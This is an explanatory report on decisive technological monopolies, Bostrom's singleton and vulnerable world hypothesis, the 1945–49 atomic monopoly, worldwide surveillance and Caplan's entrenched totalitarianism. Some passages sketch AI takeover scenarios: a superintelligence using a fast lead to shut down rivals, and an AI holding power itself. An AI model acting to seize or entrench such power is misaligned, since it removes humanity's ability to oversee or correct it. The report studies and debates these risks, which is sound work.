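# Security and Freedom under a Decisive Technological Monopoly

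## What a decisive technological monopoly is

A decisive technological monopoly is exclusive control of a technology strong enough to let its holder overrule every rival. The closest thing to a historical example is the period from 1945 to 1949, when only the United States had atomic bombs. Since the 1990s the debate has mostly been about two technologies that did not exist when it began, molecular nanotechnology and superintelligence. Molecular nanotechnology means machines that build products molecule by molecule, and superintelligence means artificial intelligence far more capable than any human. Some transhumanists, who favor using technology to go beyond ordinary human limits, have wanted a single controller to take charge of such a technology before anyone can wreck civilization with it. Libertarians and others have answered that the controller would end individual liberty, however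 good its intentions at the start. Philosophers and AI researchers have joined both sides, and much of what they say repeats arguments people had about the atomic bomb in the 1940s.

A decisive technological monopoly differs from a commercial monopoly, a military lead and a world government. A company that is the only seller of a product can charge more for it, but it still answers to courts and governments, which can tax it or break it up. Nobody could do that to the holder of a decisive monopoly without its consent. The country with the strongest army may still be deterred by rivals that could badly hurt it, and given time they can copy its weapons. A world government is an institution that countries could set up by treaty without any new technology, and it might be too weak to enforce its own laws. The holder of a decisive monopoly might leave every existing government in place and forbid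 only a few things.

### The singleton

Much of the debate uses the term "singleton", which the philosopher Nick Bostrom introduced. In *What is a Singleton?*, Bostrom (2005) defines it as a world order with a single decision-making agency at the highest level. This agency can prevent any threat to its existence and supremacy, from inside or outside. It also has effective control over the major features of its domain, including taxes and the division of territory. A government of the whole Earth would not qualify if independent space colonies lay within reach.

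The definition leaves open who or what the agency is. A singleton could be a democratic world republic, a world dictatorship, or a friendly superintelligent machine that nobody could threaten or thwart. Bostrom even counts a moral code, with no ruler, if everyone adopts it and it prescribes enough to coordinate behavior across the world. Such a code might tell its followers to give preferential treatment to one another. Once enough people follow it and can check whether others do, the holdouts gain by joining, and the code may spread to everyone. A singleton could also contain a great variety of people pursuing different goals, as a liberal democracy does, and a machine singleton might enforce a few background conditions so discreetly that people hardly noticed it.

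All these arrangements can solve global coordination problems, in which everyone would gain from cooperation but each party acting alone has reason not to cooperate. Bostrom's main examples are arms races, a scramble to colonize space that uses up the resources everyone wanted, and evolutionary pressures that push a population toward a way of life nobody would choose. He adds the case in which one state, elite or individual gets a decisive technology and uses it against everybody else. Bostrom recognizes that the victor might well form a singleton too, but argues that a singleton set up beforehand could have shared the benefits more fairly.

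But Bostrom also warns, as critics have ever since, that if a singleton goes bad, a whole civilization goes bad with it. When a single country is badly governed, its neighbors may overtake or invade it, some of its people can leave, new techniques arrive from abroad, and reformers can point to better-run societies. A singleton has no outside societies to provide these checks. Bostrom suggests that a good singleton might reduce the hazard by keeping different societies going within itself, but this remedy depends on the singleton already being good. He also mentions the burden of extra bureaucracy and the risks of creating a singleton by force while others can still resist.

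Bostrom thinks it more likely than not that intelligent life originating on Earth will eventually form a singleton. He cites the growth of social organization from hunter-gatherer bands through chiefdoms and city-states to nations and international bodies. He expects better surveillance, reliable lie detection and AI to help, though cryptography might hinder the more centralized kinds of singleton. A catastrophe could speed up the process, as the world wars led to the League of Nations and the United Nations. The historical trend is rather weak evidence, because each of these units had outside rivals and competition with them probably helped it grow, so the last step would have to happen for other reasons. A universal moral code would also count as a singleton, so someone could accept Bostrom's estimate and still think that one ruler with one overwhelming technology is unlikely.

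### Decisive strategic advantage

One way to create a singleton is to get very far ahead of everyone else. In his 2014 book *Superintelligence*, Bostrom defined a decisive strategic advantage as a lead, in technology and in other ways, large enough to let whoever has it take complete control of the world. The size of the lead depends on what others have. According to *Decisive strategic advantage*, an encyclopedia entry on the Effective Altruism Forum, a technology that would have let its owner dominate the world in the year 1000 might not be enough today. Dominating the world may also be much harder than destroying it, because being able to kill everyone does not by itself allow a group to rule them, particularly if another group can do the same. Exclusive control of the right technology would give its owner a decisive strategic advantage, but having a far better version than anyone else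 might too, even though that is not strictly a monopoly.

Bostrom gives the example of a race to build superintelligence. Suppose a project needs a year to take its system from human ability to strong superintelligence, and starts six months before its nearest rival. Suppose also that the first nine months are slow, up to the point where the system does most of the work of improving itself, and the last three are very fast. The leader finishes in month twelve, while the rival reaches the fast stretch only in month fifteen. For the three months in between, the leader has a superintelligence and the rival has nothing close to one, which may be enough time to shut the rival down for good. This outcome depends on the fast stretch. If AI improves gradually over many years, a six-month lead gives only a modest gap in ability, and several projects stay in the running.

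An actor with a decisive advantage may not use it. Human organizations tend to avoid risking their own survival. Conspirators must each worry that the others will throw them out next, and conquest kills people and costs money. Bostrom argues that most of these inhibitions might not apply to a superintelligent AI acting as a single agent. They would also weaken for a country so far ahead that it could disarm all the others at the press of a button, without hurting anyone. No country has been in that position, and even the United States, which came closest after 1945, was not very close.

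### The atomic monopoly, 1945 to 1949

The United States tested the first atomic bomb in July 1945 and dropped two on Japan in August. Within a year, its officials were proposing to give up the monopoly. Zaidi and Dafoe (2021), in *International Control of Powerful Technology*, trace the successive plans. A committee under Dean Acheson, a senior State Department official, and David Lilienthal, a former head of a public power agency, took advice from a group led by the physicist J. Robert Oppenheimer. The committee concluded in March 1946 that inspections alone could not prevent countries from making bombs. It proposed an Atomic Development Authority, under the United Nations, that would own all the raw material for bombs and carry out every activity with a military use. Countries could still run power plants on fuel that the authority supplied. In effect, an international agency would take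 over the American monopoly and make it permanent. In case the agency fell apart, the committee wanted the reactors and plants spread over many countries in a "strategic balance," so that no single country would be left with all of them.

President Truman chose the financier Bernard Baruch to present the plan, and Baruch changed it first. He presented his version to the United Nations on 14 June 1946 (Department of Energy, *Negotiating International Control*). It left mining and refining to private companies, removed the great powers' Security Council veto over action on atomic matters, and threatened violators with "immediate, swift, and sure punishment," possibly including atomic attack. Baruch also wanted an early survey of Soviet resources, before the United States had given up much. Zaidi and Dafoe call this a hidden American veto, because the United States could have learned what the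 Soviets had and then walked away.

The Soviet delegate Andrei Gromyko replied within a week with a plan to ban atomic weapons, destroy existing ones within three months, and leave the veto unchanged. In December ten members of the United Nations Atomic Energy Commission voted for Baruch's plan, but the Soviet Union and Poland abstained, and without Soviet support the plan failed. Zaidi and Dafoe doubt that better diplomacy would have helped. Any inspection thorough enough to reassure the Americans would have looked to Stalin like a threat to the Soviet Union's survival. Many officials in Washington expected to keep the monopoly for years and saw no need to trade it away soon. By the middle of 1946 both governments were negotiating largely for show.

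Bertrand Russell, the British philosopher, also wanted a world authority and was prepared to threaten war to get one. In *The Bomb and Civilization*, written in the month of the Hiroshima bombing, Russell (1945) argued that an international authority with the sole power to make atomic bombs would be irresistible. Five American periodicals refused his 1946 article on the subject, "The Atomic Bomb and the Prevention of War," before the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists* printed it that October, according to BRACERS's *Record Detail for 121383*, an entry in the catalog of Russell's letters. He made the case again in a London speech in December 1947. According to a report in The Spectator (1947), he dismissed resolutions outlawing the bomb as futile. He thought that controls of the kind Lilienthal had proposed might stop countries from making bombs in peacetime, but that once a war began, only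 a world government with a monopoly of the major weapons could stop them.

Russell's plan for achieving such a monopoly was more disputed than his argument for having one. In the same speech he proposed an alliance powerful enough to tell the Soviet Union to join or face war, and he wanted it done soon, while only one side had the bomb and a war might be short enough to survive. Perkins (1994), in *Bertrand Russell and Preventive War*, distinguishes this from a plain call to attack. Russell wanted war only if the Soviets refused international control, and from 1945 to 1947 he said publicly that they would probably accept it. Perkins thinks this matters morally, because Russell was not recommending something he expected to end in war. The philosopher Douglas Lackey had argued that the distinction nearly vanishes when the ultimatum is to give up sovereignty. Perkins answers that Russell asked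 for less, since the Soviets would lose the right to arm and make war but could keep their socialism.

Perkins is more accurate about what Russell wrote, but his defense depends on the forecast that the Russians would yield without war, which Russell stopped believing. In March 1948 Russell recommended the threat while offering "no opinion" on whether it would work. In a private letter that May, he wrote that he did not think the Russians would yield without war. He had not been bluffing earlier, either. "You can't threaten unless you're prepared to have your bluff called," he told an interviewer in 1959. Within three years, his argument for forcing a monopoly on the world to prevent a catastrophe had become an argument for risking a smaller catastrophe immediately.

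No government took his advice, and the monopoly ended in August 1949, when the Soviet Union tested its own bomb. Ord (2022), in *Lessons from the Development of the Atomic Bomb*, gives some of the reasons it could not last. By the end of the war the United States and Britain controlled about 90 percent of the world's high-grade uranium ore, but low-grade ore is so common that nobody could have controlled the supply for long. Soviet spies had also penetrated the American and British projects. The Americans published a semi-technical account of how they had made the bomb, and according to Zaidi and Dafoe, the Soviet secret police had 30,000 copies printed in translation. Two of Roosevelt's science advisers had warned in 1944 that other countries could catch up within four years, but the Soviet test still surprised most of American intelligence.

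The United States probably never had a decisive strategic advantage in those years. That would have required its monopoly to be strong enough and to last long enough at the same time. In an online reading group on Bostrom's chapter (KatjaGrace, 2014, *Superintelligence 7*), one participant suggested that an early attack on Soviet cities, with more bombs following quickly, could have given the United States control of the world. Another replied that the Soviet Union had survived the loss of a huge part of its territory, army and industry in 1941 and 1942, and that losing a few more cities might only have prompted Stalin to take the rest of Europe. The size of the American stockpile supports the second view, at least for the early years. By Zaidi and Dafoe's figures, it was below 20 bombs in 1947 and passed 100 only in 1949. The United States therefore had few weapons while it had exclusive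 control of the technology, and it lost that control at about the time the weapons became numerous.

### Who might hold one, and what people disagree about

In the atomic case, the possible holders of a monopoly were a state and an international agency. Later proposals add a company that develops a powerful technology first, and an AI that holds power itself instead of serving whoever built it. These holders differ in how many people they depend on. KatjaGrace remarked in the reading group that even if the United States could have dominated the world with atomic weapons, a small group inside the project would have found that hard. A state needs soldiers and officials, a company needs staff and usually a government's protection, and an international agency needs its member countries to keep cooperating. An AI that could do all its own work might not need anyone, which appeals to people who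 distrust human rulers and alarms people who want a way to stop it.

"Security" in this dispute mostly means protection from wars, terrorism or accidents that could destroy civilization or kill much of humanity. Some writers extend it to protecting each person from violence. "Freedom" means at least that people can live as they like without anyone obstructing them, and on a more demanding view that nobody has unchecked power to obstruct them. It also has a political side, which includes the choice between ruling systems. According to LessWrong's *Singleton*, an entry on a discussion site where much of the AI argument took place, a singleton would end arms races but remove that choice.

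Two questions recur in this report. The first is whether averting the danger requires a monopoly. Bostrom's *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis* considers the possibility that technological progress will at some point make the devastation of civilization extremely likely unless policing and global governance become much stronger. Even if that is right, it does not by itself show that one agency must hold all the power. The second question is whether anyone could ever remove the holder. The American nuclear monopoly ended after four years because another country was free to build a bomb. If a holder used its lead to stop everyone else from catching up, its rule might become permanent.

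## The case for worldwide surveillance

The planners of the 1940s worried about governments, because nobody else could build an atomic bomb. In his 2019 paper on the vulnerable world hypothesis, Bostrom asked what would happen if almost anybody could. An online encyclopedia entry, *vulnerable world hypothesis*, lists a 1945 speech by Russell as a forerunner. Russell said that when he walked past St. Paul's and the British Museum, he pictured them as heaps of rubble, and that the world had to abolish war to prevent such destruction. In Bostrom's main example, private individuals destroy cities, so abolishing war would not be enough. Bostrom concludes that only a system that could watch everyone on Earth could give general protection against them.

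### The urn and the easy bomb

Bostrom compares invention to pulling balls out of an urn. Most of the balls so far have been white (beneficial), and some have been gray (mildly harmful or mixed). A black ball would be a technology that by default destroys the civilization that invents it. Nobody can put a ball back, because people cannot un-invent a technology. Nobody has drawn a black ball yet, which Bostrom attributes to luck because he sees no sign that anyone has been especially careful.

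Bostrom's main example is an alternative history of nuclear weapons, which he calls "easy nukes." In 1933 the physicist Leo Szilard thought of the nuclear chain reaction. A real bomb needs several kilograms of plutonium or highly enriched uranium, which are very hard to make. Bostrom supposes instead that anyone could set off a nuclear explosion by sending an electric current through a piece of metal between two sheets of glass. Szilard would have wanted to keep this secret, but he could hardly have persuaded other physicists to stop publishing without telling them why, and telling them would have spread the secret. A government could have closed the physics departments, but the dismissed physicists would have tried to guess the reason. It could have confiscated glass and batteries, but some people would have hidden theirs. Bostrom expects that nihilists, extortionists and curious people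 would have destroyed many cities, and that the survivors would have lived with paid informers, police raids and executions on the spot, which he calls the optimistic version.

The hypothesis extends this story to any technology that would devastate civilization unless the world leaves what Bostrom calls the "semi-anarchic default condition." He defines devastation as the death of at least 15 percent of the world's people, or a drop in world output of more than half that lasts over a decade. As a share of population, that death toll is more than double the toll of both world wars and the 1918 influenza combined.

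The present world has all three features of the semi-anarchic default condition. States cannot watch people closely enough to stop nearly every serious crime, even crimes that more than 99 percent of the population strongly oppose. There is no reliable way to make states cooperate when their vital interests are at stake. People and governments have a wide range of motives. Most care a good deal about money, power and comfort, but a few would destroy civilization even if they suffered greatly for it. Bostrom calls these few the "apocalyptic residual."

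He leaves open whether the hypothesis is true, though he thinks it would be unreasonable to be confident that it is false. He gives no date for the first black ball, but he names synthetic biology as a field that could produce one.

### Four kinds of vulnerability

The "easy nukes" vulnerability, one of four kinds in the paper, exists when it is extremely easy to cause moderate harm or moderately easy to cause extreme harm. If five semi-skilled people needed a year to build one small nuclear device, terrorism would get worse but most cities would probably survive. If they could instead spend the year making a germ that kills billions after a single release, civilization would probably last only a few years.

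In the scenario that Bostrom calls "safe first strike," powerful states have a strong reason to attack. By the mid-1960s both superpowers could retaliate after a nuclear attack, largely because of missile submarines, so neither had much to gain by attacking first. Bostrom imagines a world in which submarines were easy to track and missile launches were hard to detect. The side that struck first would then have survived almost unharmed, or might have believed it would, and fear alone could have started a war.

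In Bostrom's "worse global warming" scenario, no single person can destroy civilization. The climate is several times more sensitive to carbon dioxide than it really is, so the world is heading for 15 or 20 degrees of warming instead of about 3. Each person still gains a little by burning fuel, but together they ruin the planet.

In the remaining kind, "surprising strangelets," sensible people decide to use a technology with a hidden danger, which causes an accident. The name refers to an imagined physics experiment that turns the Earth into an exotic form of matter. Bostrom's real example is Castle Bravo, an American hydrogen bomb test in 1954. Its designers expected 6 megatons and got 15 because they wrongly assumed that one of the two forms of lithium in the bomb would not contribute to the explosion. A decade earlier, physicists had calculated whether a nuclear explosion would ignite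 the atmosphere, and Bostrom thinks we were lucky that the mistake was in the lithium calculation rather than that one.

The case for watching everyone rests mainly on the chance that mass destruction will become easy for individuals or small groups, a scenario called "easy nukes". Greenhouse gases, by contrast, build up slowly, so a state can punish polluters afterwards and can tolerate missing a few. Two states that are each tempted to strike first need an enforceable agreement. Bostrom even suspects that better control at home could make wars between states worse, since the bloodiest ones depended on governments that were good at taxation, conscription and propaganda.

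### Why Bostrom settles on policing and global governance

The hypothesis predicts disaster only if technology keeps advancing and the semi-anarchic condition persists. In principle, people could avoid this by restricting technology, changing human motives, or building much stronger policing or global governance.

Bostrom thinks that stopping invention everywhere is unrealistic and would prevent so much future progress that it would itself be a catastrophe. He prefers to slow dangerous technologies and speed up protective ones. For example, he would discourage research on separating uranium with lasers, which could make bomb material cheaper, and encourage better monitoring of disease outbreaks. This could provide more time to prepare, but it would not be enough if the protective technology were much harder to develop than the destructive one.

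Cremer and Kemp (2021), in *Democratising Risk*, object that researchers dismiss bans too quickly. They ask why so few people study how to stop new technologies if those technologies create most of the risk of extinction. Technologies depend on one another, so they doubt that slowing some while speeding up others is any easier than a simple ban. They point out that the United States tried to lengthen the monsoon during the Vietnam War to disrupt enemy supplies, and that a 1976 treaty against hostile weather modification seems to have curtailed further research.

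The treaty against using weather modification as a weapon is evidence that governments can give up a weapon. But modifying the weather took a state's resources, whereas a ban on "easy nukes" would have to stop millions of people who already owned the ingredients. Bans are more promising while a technology still needs a large laboratory, and Bostrom himself favors restraint at that stage. The disagreement is largely about how many dangerous technologies people could recognize early enough to restrict them.

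The astronomer Milan Ćirković thinks researchers could recognize many of the black balls. In *Metatechnological mapping and the Ye Wenjie effect*, he proposes a map of possible technologies, like the "tech trees" in strategy games, that would show which inventions lead to which others. Researchers could use it to find the black balls and leave them in the urn. Ćirković compares this to the work of a car mechanic, who can tell which parts are likely to fail without a full description of every part. He admits that nobody is close to having such a map. A good one would also raise Szilard's problem again, because it would show anyone who wanted a black ball where to look.

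Changing people's motives could help when only a few governments or laboratories have the dangerous technology, but Bostrom sees little hope in it against easy nukes. He estimates that even halving the apocalyptic residual would cut the risk by only 5 or 10 percent, because nobody knows how destructive the technology would be. Devastating civilization might take one willing person, a hundred, or ten thousand. Halving the residual prevents disaster only if the number needed falls between half the present number and all of it. On a scale where each step is a factor of ten, that range spans about 0.3 of a step. If the number needed is equally likely to fall anywhere across three to six steps, halving the residual helps in about 5 to 10 percent of cases.

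That leaves policing and governance, and Bostrom thinks some dangers would require both. If one person could release a germ that killed billions, a single country that refused to watch its citizens would endanger everyone. He says this would be true even if the country refused because its constitution protected privacy, and he compares it to a failed state that shelters pirates. Somebody would need the power to make it comply. This could be an international institution, but Bostrom notes that, for his hypothesis, a superpower strong enough to impose a solution on everyone else would also do.

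Bostrom's argument leads to something close to a decisive monopoly, because a body that can force every state to watch its people, whatever the state's laws say, can overrule every rival on at least surveillance. He does not require it to control anything else. He also lists narrower steps, such as background checks in biology laboratories, and having a few closely monitored companies make DNA to order instead of letting anyone buy a machine that makes it. None of these would need a world authority with such powers, but each protects only against dangers already foreseen.

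### The freedom tag

Bostrom describes a "High-tech Panopticon" to show what intensive preventive policing might look like. Everyone wears a "freedom tag" around the neck, with cameras and microphones pointing in all directions. The tag continuously uploads encrypted video and sound, and AI software classifies the wearer's activities, hand movements and nearby objects. If something looks suspicious, the software sends the recording to a monitoring station, where a "freedom officer" reviews it. The officer can ask the wearer for an explanation or a better view, or can send an inspector, a police unit or a drone. People may take the tag off only in places with enough sensors of their own, which include most buildings and vehicles.

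The system has some privacy protections. Software blurs intimate body parts, and it can hide faces and names until investigators need them. Other software and people monitor the officers. Bostrom says he chose the Orwellian name on purpose, as a reminder of the ways someone could use such a system.

He writes that if the cost of monitoring one person for a year fell to about $140, monitoring everyone would take less than 1 percent of world output. The $140 covers the tag and all other monitoring costs. For the roughly 7.7 billion people alive in 2019, the total would have been about $1.08 trillion, or about 1.2 percent of that year's world output of about $88 trillion at market exchange rates. His claim holds if output is adjusted for lower prices in poorer countries, which raises it well above the $108 trillion at which the cost would be 1 percent.

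The $140 figure is more uncertain, because Bostrom assumes it without deriving it. It comes to 38 cents per person per day, which must cover the device, the uploading and analysis of round-the-clock video, the officers, and the police who support them. If there were one officer for every 1,000 people, and each cost $30,000 a year, the officers alone would take up $30 of the $140. Bostrom thinks the system might still save money overall, because it could nearly eliminate many kinds of crime and so reduce spending on police, courts and prisons, but this assumes the system would work as intended.

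### How reliable it would have to be

An example with invented numbers shows how reliable prevention would have to be. Suppose a million people have the means to cause a catastrophe, and each has a one-in-a-million chance of trying in any given year. That averages one attempt a year, or about 100 over a century. The chance of at least one attempt in a given year is 1 − (1 − 1/1,000,000)^1,000,000, or about 63 percent.

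Suppose also that the police stop a fraction *d* of the attempts, and that every attempt they miss succeeds. The expected number of catastrophes in a century is then 100 × (1 − *d*), and the chance of at least one is about 1 − e^(−100(1 − *d*)).

| Share of attempts stopped | Expected catastrophes in a century | Chance of at least one |
|---|---|---|
| 90% | 10 | over 99.9% |
| 99% | 1 | 63% |
| 99.9% | 0.1 | 9.5% |
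| 99.99% | 0.01 | 1% |

To keep the risk over a century below 10 percent, the police would have to stop about 99.9 percent of attempts. This supports Bostrom's view that ordinary policing would not be enough. The freedom tag would have to work that well for a hundred years against people trying to fool it. The 99.9 percent figure assumes that every attempt the police miss succeeds. If nine out of ten of those attempts failed anyway, because the weapon did not work or a vaccine contained the disease, stopping about 99 percent would be enough.

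Catching nearly every dangerous person also means suspecting many innocent people. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that the authorities screen 8 billion people to find 1,000 dangerous ones, using a test that detects 99.9 percent of the dangerous people and wrongly flags 0.01 percent of the rest. The test finds 999 dangerous people but also flags about 800,000 innocent ones, roughly 800 for each dangerous person it finds. It misses one dangerous person, who might be enough to cause the catastrophe.

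The harm done by false alarms depends on what happens to the people flagged. With the freedom tag, an officer looks at a recording. If the software judged each person once a day, there would be about 800,000 false alarms a day, but at five minutes each, some 8,000 officers could deal with them. False alarms would do more harm if the people flagged were imprisoned. Bostrom mentions that states might also attempt preemptive incarceration, another extreme measure, for anyone with more than, say, a 1 percent chance of attempting to destroy a city. He expects that after a few great cities had been lost, the public would accept jailing a hundred innocent people for every genuine plotter. The test in this illustration would not meet that standard, because a person it flags has only about a 1-in-800 chance of being dangerous. Its false alarm rate would have to be about eight times lower to reach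 a hundred to one.

### Turnkey totalitarianism

Bostrom argues that waiting until a black ball appears may not leave enough time to build a worldwide surveillance system. Building one would take many years, while the warning might last only days or hours. He imagines a leading laboratory publishing a paper and, a week later, a blogger explaining how anybody could use the result for mass destruction. International agreements are also slow. The superpowers achieved only limited disarmament in decades under the threat of nuclear war.

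So he considers building the system in advance and using only a small part of its power until an emergency. He calls this a system for "turnkey totalitarianism," and says it carries a risk even if nobody intends to turn the key. He quotes the writer Julian Sanchez on a similar idea, cameras in every home that the police may activate only with a warrant. Officials might respect the rule for many years, but Sanchez warned that the cameras would be hard to remove and too useful to anyone who later wanted to misuse them.

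Bostrom suggests reducing the risk by requiring several independent parties to agree before the system operates, and by giving each official only the information needed for a particular decision. He also argues that a surveillance system built carefully in calm times might make totalitarianism less likely overall, by replacing a cruder one that a frightened government would build during a crisis. Even if it made totalitarianism somewhat more likely, he thinks the protection might be worth the added risk.

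The need for speed makes these safeguards harder to design. If the authorities may have only hours to switch on full monitoring, requiring several independent parties to agree could cause a fatal delay, but letting one of them act alone in an emergency would give that party control of the system. Even on standby, the system would be intrusive, because starting it within hours would require billions of people to already own tags or live among sensors, and monitoring stations to have trained staff in place.

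### Testing the premises

Bostrom thinks it plausible that more than one person in a million belongs to an apocalyptic residual that no threat of punishment would deter. In a world of 8 billion, that is more than 8,000 people. He offers no survey or count. His evidence is that people do nearly everything imaginable for some reason or other, and that groups such as Al-Qaeda and the Japanese cult Aum Shinrikyo tried to get nuclear and biological weapons and would probably have used them. But the residual includes people with different aims. A group that wants territory or the release of prisoners might accept a bargain, which would be useless with a cult that wants the world to end. Probably far fewer people want destruction for its own sake, and many of them would be too disorganized to carry out even a fairly easy plan.

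The economist Robin Hanson, in a blog post also titled *Vulnerable World Hypothesis*, doubts that the danger is growing. He has yet to see a data series that supports the common claim among people in technology that small groups can do more and more damage with guns, germs, planes or hacking. He also worries that planning around very unlikely extremes leads to bad policy. The lack of data is a good reason to doubt that the world is already sliding toward easy nukes, but it is a weaker objection to the hypothesis itself, because a black ball could come from a single discovery with no trend beforehand. In Bostrom's story, nobody in 1932 could have predicted easy nukes by plotting the damage from earlier explosives.

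Other critics argue that better defenses could replace surveillance, such as cheap vaccines, good masks or drugs against an engineered virus. Bostrom's defenders reply that he is talking about technologies that would devastate civilization by default, so a virus that masks could stop would not be a black ball. They are right about the definition, but it means that someone who expects defenses to keep up with most weapons should think black balls unlikely and see less reason for a panopticon. Defenses also have a practical disadvantage, because a new vaccine protects nobody until people receive it, and an attacker may need to get past the defenses only once. Partial defenses would still help, since each one lowers the share of attacks that the police have to stop. Some proposals try to avoid the panopticon altogether by relying mainly on defenses spread among many people, or on monitoring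 that reveals very little about anyone.

Surveillance might also create some of the people it is supposed to catch. Ćirković points out that membership in the apocalyptic residual is not fixed, and he proposes that totalitarianism drives a significant fraction of its members into it. He names this the Ye Wenjie effect, after an astrophysicist in Liu Cixin's novel *The Three-Body Problem*. She sees Red Guards beat her father to death during China's Cultural Revolution and later invites aliens to invade the Earth. Ćirković fears a vicious circle in which growing surveillance makes more people want to destroy civilization and the authorities respond with still more surveillance.

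A novel is not evidence of how often this happens, and Ćirković gives no estimate. By the first illustration above, attempts would have to rise a thousandfold to cancel the benefit of a system that stops 99.9 percent of them, but only tenfold if the system stops 90 percent. Radicalization would therefore be most dangerous while governments were still building the system, when people would already resent it and it would still miss many attempts. It would also be dangerous if some of the people radicalized worked inside the monitoring stations.

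Some of the harm would fall on people who never think of violence. Bostrom himself says that people who believe everything they do is recorded may become guarded and conventional, and that an intolerant majority could use the system against unpopular ways of life. There is some evidence that existing surveillance already makes people more guarded. *Two Types of AI Existential Risk* (2024) cites an empirical study by Murray and colleagues, which found that self-censorship accompanied the introduction of AI surveillance in several societies. People might censor themselves less if a system looked only for preparations for mass murder, but they would have to trust that limit while wearing a camera that recorded everything.

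Worldwide surveillance could make civilization less safe as well as less free. Defenders of open societies argue that liberty drives technological progress, which supplies remedies for the dangers of earlier inventions. If every dangerous technology has a countermeasure that can be discovered, then having more people search, and search faster, shortens the time the world is exposed. A government that depended on total surveillance might also suppress harmless inventions because they threatened its own position. Bostrom, by contrast, expects strong policing and governance to make it safe for science to continue.

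The argument for speed has a weakness, since faster research also brings dangerous inventions sooner, and a countermeasure that exists only in a laboratory protects no one. But the point about suppression does not depend on speed. The officials who decided which research was too dangerous could themselves lose power because of that research, and Bostrom does not explain how to keep this interest from influencing their decisions.

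### Does Bostrom recommend it?

Readers disagree about whether Bostrom is proposing the panopticon or only examining it. Cremer and Kemp complain that the dominant approach to studying existential risk "advocates for dangerous mitigation strategies." They cite his paper as an example, describing it as an argument that the world needs extreme surveillance and policing, which an authoritarian state could then take over. In a book version of their paper, Cremer and Kemp (2024) call the chance that a remedy does more harm than good "response risk."

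The criticism caused bad feeling among people who study these risks, many of whom belong to effective altruism, a movement that tries to work out how to do the most good. In the post announcing *Democratising Risk*, Cremer wrote that she and Kemp had lost friends, collaborators and mentors in disputes over matters such as whether to publish the paper.

Bostrom's defenders replied online that Cremer and Kemp had left out the many qualifications to his argument. Bostrom writes that he offers "no judgment about the overall balance" of the arguments for and against surveillance and global governance. He claims only to have found a *pro tanto* reason for them, meaning one that counts in their favor but might be outweighed. He adds that the strength of this reason is roughly proportional to the probability that the hypothesis is true. Ćirković, who would rather avoid the panopticon, also thinks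 that some critics have misunderstood Bostrom. In Ćirković's reading, Bostrom's measures become more drastic only as the threat does, and something like the panopticon may be necessary if we are unlucky.

The critics answered that what Bostrom privately intends matters less than what his readers take away. He published in a policy journal, and his paper opens with a box of policy implications. In it he writes that civilization "would need a system of ubiquitous real-time worldwide surveillance" to have a general capacity to deal with easily made weapons of mass destruction. In the conclusion he suggests that people who can influence policing or global governance should consider that fundamental changes in those areas may be the only general protection. He and Matthew van der Merwe published a popular version in the magazine *Aeon* in 2021, which ends with much the same advice. Turnkey totalitarianism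 also featured prominently in his public talks and interviews.

Bostrom therefore recommends that powerful people take seriously the idea of putting a camera around everyone's neck, not that they do it. But he explains the reasons for it much more fully than the reasons against, and says he will write "almost nothing" about the potential downsides because they are already well known. The decision depends on those downsides, because a government considering the system would have to compare the chance of a black ball with the chance that the system would fall into the wrong hands and stay there. The economist Bryan Caplan had already raised the latter danger about world government in general.

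## How a monopoly of power could become permanent

In "The Totalitarian Threat," a chapter of Bostrom and Ćirković's *Global Catastrophic Risks* (2008), Caplan considers whether a totalitarian government could achieve entrenchment, meaning become so secure that nothing inside or outside it could remove it. By "totalitarian" he means a government that sets out to remake its people, using an official ideology, a single party, police terror, and control of the army, the news and the economy. Such governments killed more than 100 million civilians in the twentieth century, but the main ones did not last long. Nazi Germany survived for less than thirteen years, and the Soviet Union and China became much milder after Stalin and Mao died. Ordinary dictatorships have lasted longer. Caplan thinks the totalitarian governments' short lives were largely luck. This matters because people worried about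 the far future could mostly ignore such governments if they were bound to be short-lived.

### Why past regimes softened

Only military defeat removed the Nazis. Caplan sees no serious opposition to Hitler inside Germany, and Hitler's generals wanted a less aggressive foreign policy than he did, so a more cautious Hitler might have ruled until he died of natural causes.

The Soviet Union and China changed because their leaders died and different people replaced them. Nikita Khrushchev, who succeeded Stalin, killed far fewer people and released most of the slave laborers. His successors silenced public criticism of Stalin but did not bring back mass murder. By 1985 the party was running out of reliable veterans of the Stalin years, and it chose the 54-year-old Mikhail Gorbachev, whose moderate reforms escalated until the country broke up in 1991. In China, Deng Xiaoping came to power soon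 after Mao's death in 1976 and in effect made farming private again.

Caplan concludes that these systems changed because their new leaders were unwilling to keep sacrificing lives and wealth to maintain them. He rejects the view, common in the West, that they changed because they did not work, since they were most secure when they worked worst. Mao's Great Leap Forward starved 30 million people without threatening his rule, and conditions were comparatively good when the reforms began. More ruthless parties could have prevented the changes. The Soviet leadership could have considered only hard-liners for leader in 1985, and Mao could have had Deng killed.

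The leaders lost their faith largely by comparing their countries with freer ones. Senior officials were the people most likely to travel, and they could see that foreigners were richer and happier. A totalitarian regime can close its borders so that its future leaders don't see this and lose faith too, but then it cannot borrow foreign ideas, and it may fall so far behind that its neighbors can overthrow it at little risk.

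North Korea has survived isolation better than Caplan's theory would suggest. The Kim family has ruled the largely closed country since 1948 and has twice passed power from father to son. Caplan expects the neighbors of such a country to overwhelm it in the long run, but nuclear weapons let a poor country deter much richer ones. The historical sample is also small, since Caplan counts the whole collapse of the Soviet bloc as basically one observation.

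### A world with nothing to compare

A totalitarian world government would escape the dilemma because its officials would have no richer country to visit, and it could stagnate without falling behind anyone. Stagnation might even help it survive, because forbidding all change is easier than working out which changes are dangerous. A world divided among a few totalitarian states, as in George Orwell's novel *1984*, would be almost as stable, unless a region broke away, became freer and made the others look bad.

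Caplan expects any world government to begin democratically, perhaps as regional unions like the European Union grow and merge. He fears it would decay later, with no free countries left outside to correct it. He thinks exaggerated fears of doom could persuade people to create it, and he asks those who want the world to unite against such threats to consider whether unification is the greater danger.

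A world government would still have a succession problem, since a new leader could have doubts without ever seeing another country. In a preview of the chapter on the economics site Econlib (2005), Caplan called anything that helps solve this problem the great technological danger. He was less concerned about surveillance, because the later Soviet Union kept its people afraid by jailing a few thousand dissidents a year. The real threat to the regime came from senior party members who hid their doubts. Brain scans might expose them, and genetic screening might keep them out of the party. Drugs or genetic engineering might make the whole population docile. Life extension would avoid the succession problem altogether, and Caplan thinks Stalin and Mao might still be in power if they had stayed healthy.

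He may underrate surveillance here. Doubters need allies before they can change much, and a system like Bostrom's freedom tag would record officials' private conversations as well as everyone else's.

### Caplan's estimates

Caplan estimated the chance that a world totalitarian government will arise within the next thousand years and last at least that long.

| Condition | Caplan's estimate |
|---|---|
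| No condition | 5% |
| Genetic screening for personality becomes cheap and accurate, and parents are free to use it as they like | 3% |
| The same screening exists under extensive government regulation | 10% |
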